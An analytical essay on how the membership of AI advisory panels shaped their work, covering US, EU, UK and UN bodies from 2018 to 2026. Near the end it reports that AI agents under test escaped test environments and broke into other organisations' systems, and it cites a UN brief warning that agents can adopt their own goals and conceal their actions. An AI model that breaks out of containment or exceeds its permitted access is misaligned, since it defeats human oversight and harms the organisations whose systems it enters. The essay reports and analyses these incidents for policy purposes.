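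The budget has a similar weakness. The task force started from what one agency had spent on advanced computing for about 19,000 users, and calculated that the agency would have needed over $1 billion in six years to meet demand, or about $53 million for every 1,000 users. It then assumed that every federally funded AI researcher would use the new service to some extent, and that the average user would need about as much computing as a typical user of existing machines. This is a sensible way for engineers to size a system, but it doesn't show how much extra research the money would produce or how many of those researchers could already get enough computing elsewhere.

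Part of Mittelsteadt's criticism doesn't apply to the service, however. He was concerned with barriers to entry in the AI market, but the service was mainly for universities, students and non-profits, along with small firms that had won federal research grants. A university laboratory with a small grant often can't afford to rent computers from a cloud company, as a start-up with investors can. Evidence that computing costs don't keep companies out of the market therefore wouldn't settle whether they keep academics out of research.

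It is also unclear how much the membership was to blame. One member, Julia Lane, a professor at New York University, is an economist and could have raised the economic question. Mittelsteadt credited the Biden administration with adding an "auxiliary" economist and a nontechnical policy expert. Whoever its members were, the task force had to cover nine things that the law required in the plan, including goals, ownership, security requirements and agency roles. Nearly all of them concerned how to build and run the service, and none required an analysis of the market for computing.

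The members could still have questioned the service, because Congress had asked whether it was advisable. Their formal finding, that it was both feasible and advisable, took one sentence, and they went on to the plan. People who had spent their careers on supercomputers probably found the answer obvious. In that respect they resemble the surgeons who rated their own operation highly, although the law had already pushed the task force toward the same answer. Mittelsteadt did not say that the service was a bad idea or that the task force had failed.

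Congress has not funded the plan as the task force proposed. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which the task force had chosen to run the service, launched a pilot in January 2024. The pilot has since supported more than 800 research projects, with contributions from over 25 private-sector partners, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. In September 2026 the NSF announced a permanent operations centre. Senators from both parties had reintroduced a bill earlier that year to establish the service formally, but the service still lacked permanent status. The NSF has announced a separate $100 million programme of regional computing hubs.

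It remains disputed whether the task force was right about the problem. The NSF described access to AI infrastructure in 2026 as still "highly uneven". In January 2026 one of its senior officials, Ellen Zegura, said that the agency would be priced out of the highest end of computing and should aim for the level just below, according to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*. These statements support the task force, but they come from an agency that is asking for money to provide computing. The 800 projects are also weak evidence, because researchers will nearly always accept free computing, even when they could do their work without it.

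The supercomputing centres at the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run the new operations centre. Dan Stanzione, the head of the Texas centre, and Michael Norman, a professor at San Diego, both sat on the task force. Few American institutions have run anything on that scale, so there is nothing improper in this overlap. But some of the people who judged the service advisable worked for the institutions best placed to operate it. An economist with no stake in supercomputing would have been in a better position to ask whether the country needed it.

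### Panels that can raise their own questions

Membership matters more when a panel can choose some of its questions. The American task force had a deadline and a list of questions fixed by law, so an unusual member had little room to change its direction. The Scottish government's Covid-19 advisory group had more freedom. Its chairman, Andrew Morris, estimated that ministers had commissioned about 80% of its advice, and it offered unprompted advice eight times, on subjects from testing to risk communication. He considered this a strength. But a group will only volunteer advice on problems its members notice, and this one had no experts in health economics or ethics.

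A narrow panel is safer if the government asks it precise questions and gets advice on everything else from other people. If the government expects the panel to warn it about things it hasn't thought of, as the EU does with its Scientific Panel, the warnings it gets will probably depend on who the members are. To warn about what a new model can do, the panel needs people who have tested such models, but they may be no better than anyone else at noticing that hospitals or courts are unprepared.

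## What did the broad European and British AI advisory groups of 2018 to 2023 achieve?

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence is the obvious test of Zenner's complaint that Europe's expert groups contained only AI generalists. The European Commission set it up in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines and policy recommendations. Britain had a similar body, the AI Council, from 2019 to 2023. The Commission and the British government both wanted a broad membership, and both groups did most of their work before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If breadth makes a group miss new technology, there should be evidence of it in their records.

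### Who the members were

The Commission chose 52 people from 500 applicants, according to VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board*. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google and Airbus, or 26 including industry lobby groups. Ten came from organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights, and only four were experts in ethics. The proportions barely changed as the Commission replaced members who left. Breton (2022), then the EU's internal market commissioner, told the European Parliament that the final membership was 23 from industry, 17 from universities, six from civil society and four from public bodies.

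Most of the companies in the group, such as Bosch, BMW, Bayer and the insurer AXA, used AI in some other business, and their staff knew more about factories or insurance claims than about the newest models. But the group also included Jakob Uszkoreit of Google Brain, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Another member, Jaan Tallinn, had invested early in the AI company DeepMind and co-founded CSER, the research centre that studies threats to human survival and issued *EU ethics guidelines published*. Zenner's description therefore fits most of the group's members, but his "only" is wrong.

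ITPro's *Expert appointments boost government's AI Council* lists the British council's 22 members. Its chair, Tabitha Goldstaub, ran a large AI conference. The members included Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, Chris Bishop, who directed Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge, and Neil Lawrence, a professor who was also a director of machine learning at Amazon. Others came from Mastercard, the BBC's children's department, an online grocer and the academy that trains the health service's digital leaders. Working at a leading AI company does not necessarily involve testing its models, and Suleyman was an executive. Still, the council had better connections to frontier AI companies than most government committees have had.

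### An ethics code in nine months

*The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) describes how the European group worked. Smuha coordinated the group for the Commission, so her account is well informed but also defends the group. The Commission gave the members six months to draft the guidelines and three more to revise them, and wanted a second report, on policy, soon afterwards. The members met nine times. At first they did not share a vocabulary, since computer scientists and ethicists mean different things by "bias". More than 500 people commented on the draft.

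The group published its guidelines in April 2019. They centred on "trustworthy AI", meaning AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. The members derived seven requirements, such as human oversight, privacy and accountability, from four ethical principles, and turned the requirements into a list of questions for anyone building or using an AI system. They had planned to test the list on real cases before releasing it but ran out of time. Companies and other organisations tested the published list until December 2019, and the group issued a final version in July 2020, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*.

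Klöver and Fanta, who were otherwise critical, called the guidelines "remarkably concrete" compared with earlier codes that only listed virtues. For example, the group wanted developers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before building it.

The second report, in June 2019, set out 33 actions for the EU and its member states, according to Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU High Level Working Group on AI* (2019). In it, the group went beyond voluntary ethics by asking the Commission to consider binding rules for AI that could significantly affect people's lives, including compulsory record-keeping, audits and advance checks.

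### The argument over red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was one of the four ethics experts and became the group's best-known critic. He told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the fashion retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", things nobody should do with AI in Europe. After several workshops, they proposed a list that included scoring citizens' behaviour, automatically identifying people by their faces, research on autonomous weapons, and AI that hides that it is a machine. Industry members then pushed to remove the term from the whole document, and the final version listed "concerns" instead.

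Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, gave a similar account. She said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby Digitaleurope, had worked to get the term deleted. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Pachl pointed out that the software company SAP was in effect present three times, through an employee, a lobby association and the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. She added that the group had no academic expert on data protection.

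In slides for a seminar at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated". In a newspaper article the next month, which Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reprints in part, he called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", since only people can be trustworthy. He also accused the industry of "ethics washing", or using ethics debates to decorate an investment strategy and put off laws. Yet he called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject.

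Smuha's main answer was that the group adopted its text by consensus, so no bloc could impose its views on the others, and any member could refuse to sign and publish a dissent. Nobody did, including Metzinger. This is a good reply to the claim that industry wrote the guidelines, but a weaker one to the claim that industry removed things from them, because under a consensus rule a determined bloc can stop a passage without outvoting anyone. She also noted that the members had kept a milder form of the idea. They wrote that if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, work on the AI system should not go ahead in that form. Critics also complained that the guidelines were voluntary, but the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines.

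Breton defended the number of companies, writing that the two reports covered research, business, law and data protection and that the Commission needed firms of different sizes from different sectors. That explains why a group might want many companies, but not why it had so few ethicists when its first task was to write a code of ethics.

Other critics wanted different things from the June recommendations. In *EU AI Recommendations Err By Doubling Down on Ethics*, Chivot (2019), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, liked the proposals on talent and research but thought the group had missed a chance to ask for reform of Europe's data protection law. Access Now, a digital rights organisation with its own member in the group, argued in *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* that the recommendations fell short of protecting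 human rights.

In *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations* (2020), Michael Veale, a technology law scholar at University College London, criticised the group's framing of the issues, its representation and its expertise. He thought it had neglected the power and infrastructure that underpin the modern information economy. A person who tests AI models for a living would not necessarily have filled this gap, but someone who studies data markets might have, as might the data protection academic whose absence Pachl regretted.

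### What reached the law

The Commission welcomed the guidelines on the day the group published them. It lists several later policies that drew on the group's work, including the 2020 White Paper on AI. Metzinger and his fellow member Mark Coeckelbergh disagreed, arguing in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts when it wrote the White Paper.

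EU lawmakers cited the group in the AI Act. *Recital 27* refers to the 2019 guidelines and their seven principles, which it describes as non-binding. Under *Recital 7*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the rules for high-risk AI should take the guidelines into account. Recitals explain a law without creating duties, but the Act's binding rules for high-risk systems cover many of the same topics as the guidelines, including data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight and robustness.

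Metzinger's red lines also fared better than he had feared. Two months after the guidelines appeared, the same 52-member group recommended a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals, as ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* records. The Act now bans social scoring, restricts the police's use of live facial recognition in public places, and in most cases requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, but it does not cover military weapons. Industry members may well have won the argument over wording in April 2019, but the Commission still proposed a law two years later.

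It is harder to judge how much of this the group caused. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, promised in the summer of 2019 to propose AI legislation within 100 days of taking office. She was going to act whatever the experts wrote, so the group probably influenced the content of the law more than the decision to have one. The group's seven requirements gave officials a ready-made list, and at least some of the companies that would have to comply had already agreed to it.

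### The models nobody wrote rules for

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 classified AI systems by their intended use, so a system for screening job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was not. This approach works badly for a model that can do both jobs, and the proposal had no specific rules for such models. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes how negotiators added separate rules for general-purpose AI before the Act became law. Critics of broad expert groups can reasonably ask whether the Commission's advisers should have anticipated this problem.

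The group's description of AI looks bad in hindsight. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) contains the sentence "All current AI is still domain-specific", and Smuha was still describing existing systems that way in August 2019. But in February 2019 OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a language model that could translate, summarise and answer questions without separate training for each task, though it did most of these badly. Someone working on language models could have told the group that its description was going out of date.

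To get from there to a rule, though, the specialist would have had to predict that larger versions would keep improving, that companies would build thousands of products on them, and that a law based on intended use would therefore leave a gap. A few people at the leading laboratories expected something like this, but most experts did not. Those in the 2022 forecasting tournament still underestimated progress two years after OpenAI had shown the much stronger GPT-3. The draft included that sentence even though Uszkoreit, who knew language models as well as almost anyone in the world, was a member of the group.

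#### The paragraph on long-term risks

The group did discuss more capable AI, and its disagreement about it is the best evidence on who in a mixed group notices distant risks. In the same draft, a short section on "potential longer-term concerns" mentioned artificial consciousness, AI that makes its own moral judgements, and a general AI that improves itself without supervision. The drafters warned that a self-improving system might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had built them in carefully. They thought the probability might be very low and the harm very high, and advised spending money to reduce the uncertainty. According to a note above the section, the members had not agreed on it.

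Metzinger wanted to keep this section. Virginia Dignum, a professor who works on the ethics of AI, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if it stayed, according to Klöver and Fanta. Smuha reports that members were still arguing about general AI in the last hour of their last meeting, and that the disagreement often did not follow stakeholder lines. The final guidelines kept only a footnote on the disagreement, in which some members took such risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom 2019), a blog post by a Swedish mathematician who had helped Metzinger with drafts, quotes Metzinger's verdict that the substance on long-term risks "has been destroyed".

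In October 2026 the EU's Scientific Panel held its special meeting on loss of control and self-improving AI, a topic close to what the deleted section had recommended monitoring in Europe. But the 2019 dispute does not fit the idea that closeness to the technology decides who is right. A philosopher of mind argued for the warning, two academics who had thought hard about AI for years argued against it, and none of the three built large models. Even if the section had survived, it would not have given the Commission a rule for language models, because it warned about consciousness and runaway self-improvement and placed both in "the very distant future".

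#### Who was watching in 2020

A better case for specialists concerns the period after the group delivered its policy recommendations in June 2019. Its final checklist followed in July 2020. GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, eleven months before the Commission proposed the law. By then a specialist in frontier AI would have needed much less foresight, because anyone who had used the model could see that it did many different things fairly well. The group's members had no standing duty to tell the Commission about it, and the officials drafting the law did not change its basic design. A permanent group with the same mix of members might have caught this, whereas even a panel of the world's best specialists would have missed it if the Commission had closed it in 2019.

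Diplomats and officials from the member states also began repairing the law without frontier specialists. By the end of 2021, a year before ChatGPT, they were debating how it should treat general-purpose AI. After that the obstacles were mostly political. France's president lobbied for exemptions for companies that publish their models openly, such as the French firm Mistral. According to campaigners cited in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. The campaigners also said companies fiercely resisted rules for these models in private while calling for regulation in public. Their account is partisan, since they wanted stricter rules, but by then those involved knew what the technology was.

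### Britain's AI Council

The British government created the AI Council as part of a £1 billion deal with the AI industry, mainly to encourage businesses and public services to adopt AI and use it responsibly. Its remit did not include tracking the most advanced models. In January 2021 the council published an *AI Roadmap* with 16 recommendations on research, skills, data, public trust and adoption. Its most prominent request was for a national AI strategy. That September the government published a ten-year strategy, in which it promised to invest in the long-term needs of AI research and business, help the whole economy use AI, and get the regulation right.

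This uptake is about as good as an advisory body can hope for, though ministers may have wanted a strategy anyway. Ministers also wrote in the strategy that they took seriously the long-term risk of a general AI whose goals do not match ours, a risk that the European group had reduced to a footnote. It isn't clear whether the council influenced that sentence.

Two years later, in June 2023, Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, criticised the council in a joint report on AI. Carter's *UK Gov Establishing “Wider Group of Expertise” In Lieu of AI Council* quotes their charge that the government's advisers did not notice transformers, or the language models built on them, until ChatGPT was in the headlines. They wanted the government to dissolve the council and give priority to "meaningful input from leading global tech companies".

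Blair and Hague's diagnosis and remedy don't fit together well. The council already included people from DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon, so if it really had failed to mention transformers, its members' lack of contact with the technology can't be the whole reason. Blair and Hague also wrote that industry figures had privately warned of major risks. People in industry knew about these risks, but for some reason that knowledge did not reach officials through the formal channels. Council members may have owed their employers confidentiality, or kept to their remit, which was adoption, or raised the subject in meetings and been ignored by officials.

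The council met for the last time on 21 June 2023. The government said this was because members' fixed terms of up to three years were ending. It had already announced in March that it would review the council's role, so the Blair and Hague report may have hurried the end but probably did not cause it. Ministers promised a "wider group" of experts, with a continuing role for former council members, to advise on science and technology generally.

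#### Counting years at the frontier

By then the government had started a different kind of body for the most advanced models. In April 2023 it announced a taskforce on foundation models, another name for general-purpose models, with £100 million to spend. In June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor, as chair. By September the body was calling itself the Frontier AI Taskforce and a "startup inside government", according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* (2023). It was meant to do safety research and test models itself, so that AI companies would not be "marking their own homework".

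In its first progress report, the taskforce wrote that its staff now had more than 50 years of combined experience at the frontier of AI, including time at DeepMind and Microsoft. If this was the right metric for the state's capacity in frontier AI, it wrote, it had increased that capacity tenfold in 11 weeks. This implies that the British state had started with about five years of such experience, roughly as much as one mid-career researcher has.

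This is an unusually clear statement of the case for frontier specialists, and the number does capture a kind of experience that the AI Council's 22 distinguished members could not supply. But it measures the experience people brought rather than what the group achieved. It also includes a year spent training models at a company but leaves out a decade spent running hospital computer systems, though both matter for deciding whether a model is safe to use on patients.

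The taskforce's leaders looked beyond the metric when they chose outside advisers. Of the seven people they added to the advisory board that September, only two were AI researchers: Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, and Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's work on aligning language models. Three were national security officials, one led the body that represents Britain's medical colleges, and one was the prime minister's representative for a coming summit on AI safety. Ollie Ilott, a civil servant who had led the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team, directed the taskforce, while specialists did the testing.

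Comparing the taskforce with the AI Council can easily mislead, because the taskforce had a budget and full-time researchers. A part-time council could not have tested models, however many specialists it had. The taskforce later became the UK AI Security Institute, which has a permanent technical staff.

### Scoring the two groups

On the four tests of performance, the two groups look like this:

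| Test | EU High-Level Expert Group | UK AI Council |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mixed. Its main concerns, such as scoring and hidden AI, held up, but its draft described all AI as domain-specific just as that was changing | Unclear. Critics blamed it for missing language models, but most of its advice was about investment and skills, which is hard to mark right or wrong |
| Timeliness | Good for the law as a whole, too early for general-purpose models | Good for the 2021 strategy, poor on language models if its critics are right |
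| Acceptance | Fairly good. Every member signed, though critics attacked it both for too much ethics and for too much industry | Good at first, but leading figures from both main parties wanted to abolish it by 2023 |
| Uptake | High, though partly in recitals that bind nobody | High, since the government wrote the strategy it had asked for |

Both groups did best on uptake, which says least about the quality of their advice.

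The table can't show whether different members would have done better, because neither government ran a second group. The two groups can't serve as controls for each other, as the panels in Raine's experiment could, because they had different remits, sizes and deadlines, and both had a broad membership. If both overlooked general-purpose models, the cause could be their breadth, but it could equally be the date or the questions ministers asked.

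Outsiders will also tend to underestimate what these groups noticed, because published reports record what a group agreed on and leave out warnings that individual members gave officials in private. It is also easier in hindsight to see which technology mattered. In 2018 much of the excitement at the leading laboratories was about systems that taught themselves to play games such as Go, and language models were a smaller field. A government that had filled its panel with frontier specialists that year would have got several experts on game-playing AI. They might have urged ministers to prepare for that kind of system, and we can't know whether they would have noticed GPT-2 any sooner than the 52 people in Brussels did.

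## How do the EU's specialist panel and the UN's broader panel compare so far?

Since the summer of 2026, two advisory bodies with different kinds of members have been working at the same time, whereas the High-Level Expert Group had no specialist panel alongside it. The European Commission chose the sixty members of its Scientific Panel mainly for their knowledge of general-purpose AI. The UN General Assembly chose forty people for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, aiming to cover many disciplines and every region of the world. Both panels were new when AI companies disclosed that their agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped test environments and got into other organisations' computers.

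### Whom the Commission chose

In June 2025, the Commission invited applications from people with expertise in general-purpose models, the effects of AI, or a related field. Applicants needed a PhD or equivalent experience and had to be independent of any AI provider, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). The call was therefore open to lawyers and economists who study the effects of AI, as well as to people who build or test models.

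Under the rules, every EU country should also have at least one member, and none may have more than three. The same applies to the countries of EFTA, a trade association of Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. At least 80% of members (48 people) must come from the EU or EFTA. Between equally qualified candidates, the Commission preferred the one whose gender was underrepresented.

Zenner's article mostly attacked these quotas. The panel was set up under an implementing act, a secondary law that needed the member states' approval, and Zenner wrote that they had used this to press the Commission for guaranteed seats. He doubted that a country as small as Malta or Cyprus could always supply someone ready to help Europe through unprecedented developments in AI. The rules require the Commission to take a national expert only if a candidate meets the criteria and the panel as a whole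 still covers the necessary expertise. Zenner wanted the Commission to use this exception, and ideally to ignore nationality and look for world-renowned researchers.

The European Commission's published list of members allows a partial check on his worry. Fifty of the sixty come from the EU or EFTA, and the other ten are from Australia, Britain, Canada, China, Egypt, Ukraine and the United States. The Commission could have appointed two more people from outside the EU and EFTA, so the 80% rule alone did not keep any American or British evaluator off the panel. The cap of three members per country may have mattered more. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden all reached it, so a strong fourth candidate from any of them could not have been appointed. All 27 EU countries have a member, including Malta and Cyprus. Seventeen European countries have exactly one, and outsiders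 can't tell how many of those people would have won a place in an open competition.

The quotas are also looser than they sound because they depend on citizenship rather than workplace. Mantas Mazeika holds a Lithuanian seat but works for the Center for AI Safety in the United States. Ten members belong to ELLIS (2026), a European network of machine learning researchers. Among them, Alessandro Abate represents Italy but works at the University of Oxford, and Sahar Abdelnabi is Egyptian but works in Tübingen, Germany. A small country can give its seat to any of its citizens, wherever they live, which makes Zenner's problem easier to solve, though it may not help Malta.

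Several members are the kind of third-party evaluators he asked for. Besides Mazeika, they include Marius Hobbhahn, co-founder of Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour; Adam Gleave, co-founder of the American safety research group FAR.AI; and Hjalmar Wijk, who has worked at the evaluation group METR.

Other members are academic computer scientists, such as Maarten de Rijke of the University of Amsterdam and Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University in Sweden. Their university posts don't show whether they have tested a frontier model, though some of them certainly have. Heintz and the French roboticist Raja Chatila both sat on the High-Level Expert Group of 2018, so the Commission did not make the complete break with earlier groups that Zenner wanted.

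The EU panel also includes people whose main expertise is in law, economics or politics. Michèle Finck works on AI regulation at the University of Tübingen, which announced her appointment in *Michèle Finck and the CZS Institute for AI and Law* (2026). Jakub Growiec is an economist in Warsaw, Emilija Stojmenova Duh was Slovenia's minister for digital transformation, and Halldóra Mogensen is a former member of Iceland's parliament. The Commission has published no breakdown by type of expert, and any count would depend on how the types were defined. The Commission recruited for specialist expertise, but the result is a mixed group with a strong core of specialists.

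The members also nominated leaders who did not make their names by building models. Under the rules in the European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), members recommend a chair and vice-chair by simple majority and the Commission appoints them. They nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former director of CSER, the Cambridge research centre on threats to human survival, and Nicolas Moës, who has led a think tank on AI governance.

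### What the EU panel can do

The members have two formal powers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. They can issue a qualified alert if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it belongs in the Act's category of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. An alert needs a simple majority, which is 31 votes if everyone takes part, and must identify the company and give the facts and reasons. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and ask for changes, or place the model in the systemic-risk category, which brings extra duties such as reporting serious incidents.

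The second power has a lower threshold. One member, acting as rapporteur, can ask the Commission to demand information from a company if at least a third of the members agree. The AI Office may refuse.

These thresholds affect how many specialists the panel needs. An evaluator who distrusts a company's test results needs only 19 colleagues to back a request for the test records, so she doesn't have to persuade members who can't check her argument. If the records arrive, the other forty can judge whether she was right. Twenty members who understand testing could therefore start an inquiry on their own, but they would need at least eleven more votes to raise an alarm. This is a reason to include a solid block of frontier specialists, but not to fill every seat with them.

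Individual members can also evaluate models for the AI Office, and the Commission pays those who take on specific tasks. In return, they must keep what they learn confidential.

### Whom the UN chose

The UN panel has no power over any company. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 to write annual reports on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, with short briefs on urgent subjects in between. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the panel's work should be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The panel documents where scientists agree and disagree, and governments decide what to do.

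More than 2,600 people were candidates for the UN panel's 40 places. The United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* lists the three UN bodies that reviewed them: the telecommunications agency ITU, the education and science agency UNESCO, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Secretary-General António Guterres then proposed a shortlist, and the General Assembly appointed the members for three years. They come from 37 countries and, like members of the EU panel, serve in a personal capacity. Addressing their first meeting in March 2026, Guterres said their mandate was "intentionally broad" and ran from frontier systems to the effects already reaching societies and economies, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial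 Intelligence*.

The two co-chairs' backgrounds show the intended range. Yoshua Bengio is one of the most famous AI researchers and has warned in recent years about the risks of advanced AI. Maria Ressa is a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021 for defending press freedom.

Governments argued less about which disciplines to include than about who might control the UN panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted governments to have some channel for guiding the panel and a larger role in nominating experts, but richer countries strongly opposed any such channel. Nearly everyone wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, yet four of the panel's forty members work mainly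 for large American ones. Unable to agree on detailed principles, the governments adopted a vague resolution that did not settle how the panel would make its rules.

That outcome lets the AI panel work faster than the UN's climate panel. Governments define the climate panel's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, and a full cycle takes six or seven years. No government or UN office approves what the AI panel writes. Oweke points out that this speed leaves less time for outside review, and the short briefs get even less scrutiny than the annual reports.

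### The July report and a complaint about its emphasis

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting and five days before governments met in Geneva for a new annual conference on AI governance. The report covers seven domains, including the economy, security, human rights, and child safety. Its main warning is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The members also described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act on but may get it too late.

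A week later, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden questioned how the panel had set its priorities. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) wrote that the members had emphasised frontier AI and catastrophic risk and treated the inequalities and scattered harms caused by existing systems much less thoroughly. They thought this emphasis mirrored the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. They did not doubt those members' integrity, but they objected that the panel had not explained how it chose and ranked its topics, so readers couldn't tell whether the order reflected a considered judgement or just the panel's membership.

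If they are right, the case suggests that a broad membership does not guarantee a broad agenda. A panel with members from 37 countries can still follow its best-known specialist, much as a chair who weights opinions by reputation can cancel the benefit of a varied group.

The evidence for the complaint is mixed. Tucker and colleagues gave no count of pages or findings, and the report does deal with present harms. *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*, an article in the South African newspaper The Citizen, lists several, including AI-made images of child sexual abuse, deepfakes that disproportionately harm women and children, and chatbots that flatter disturbed users, which the panel linked to documented deaths. But the report could cover these harms and still emphasize the most advanced systems. Ressa summed up the conclusions by saying that the pace is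 not slowing, power is concentrating and "control is not guaranteed", and two of those three points are mostly about those systems. Her background is in journalism, not AI, so her choice of points is a small sign that members outside Bengio's field shared the emphasis, although co-chairs tend to stick to an agreed message.

The panel does not appear to have answered the criticism directly. Ressa came closest to defending it on launch day, before the critics had written, when she told reporters that the panel had deliberately been cautious and had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). A consensus rule makes it harder for one famous member to insert a private worry, but it applies to each finding separately, so the members could have agreed on every finding without agreeing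 on which deserved the most space.

Virginia Dignum has objected to giving long-term risks prominence since at least 2019, when she threatened to leave the EU's High-Level Expert Group if it kept its section on them. Her objection reflects her research agenda as much as the report may reflect Bengio's. She is not hostile to the panel itself, and the article discloses that she served on the earlier UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

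Tucker and colleagues also found that the UN panel warned against relying on AI companies' tests of their own models, but relied heavily on evidence from those companies and groups close to them. The panel's 40 members read and summarise research, and they have little alternative when hardly anyone else can test the newest models. The EU panel has an advantage here, at least on paper, because its members can ask for a company's records or take part in an evaluation.

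### Two responses to the same incidents

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests, and Google reported a similar case on 18 September.

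Before anyone outside the companies knew about the break-ins, the UN panel's July report warned that there were "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". The warning was general and named no company or date, but it compares well with the High-Level Expert Group's draft, which had described all AI as domain-specific.

#### The UN brief

On 21 September, less than eight weeks after the disclosures, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the OpenAI case. It released an unedited version to reach world leaders as they gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions. Researchers had long said that losing control of an AI system would require a goal that its designers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment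 that allows it. Bengio said that all three had now come together outside a laboratory. The panel was more worried about current training methods than about OpenAI's obvious neglect of basic security. It warned that these methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own and hide what they do, in which case better security would not be enough.

The members could write this quickly because specialists elsewhere had done the investigating. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, they drew on the two companies' disclosures, an independent investigation by METR and wider research. Similarly, the family doctors in Raine's experiment did better when given a good review of the evidence. A broad panel can interpret a technical incident competently if people with access have already examined it and published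 their findings. If METR had not been given access, the members would have had little beyond the companies' own accounts.

The panel kept to its mandate and made no recommendations, but described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage dangerous systems. The difference between describing and recommending was lost the same day. The press release quoted one member, the AI engineering researcher Qinghua Lu, as saying "We need to adapt existing safeguards", and the news agency dpa-AFX reported that the panel had called for safeguards to be adapted.

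The brief's effect is hard to separate from other events at the time. Guterres strongly supported it, and on the same day 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must remain under human direction. They also wanted governments to explore an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. Diplomats negotiate such declarations in advance, so the brief can hardly have caused this one, though it gave the signatories a scientific document to cite. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that the heads of the leading AI companies were also calling for a slower pace by then. Sam Altman was due to address the Security Council that week.

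#### The EU panel's questions

The companies privately briefed the Commission on the incidents before the public heard about them, and by 31 July officials were in talks with both companies, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine makers of general-purpose models. Soares (2026) noted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that a European association of small technology firms complained that Europe's response so far had been silence.

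The EU panel's first public response was its special meeting on 9 October, ten weeks after Anthropic's disclosure and 18 days after the UN brief. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, convened the meeting and told members that the AI Office had already sent a first round of formal requests for information to the makers of the most advanced models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of, as well as outside evaluation and the monitoring of use. Virkkunen said that about ten companies, some of them Chinese, received the requests (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, in Polish).

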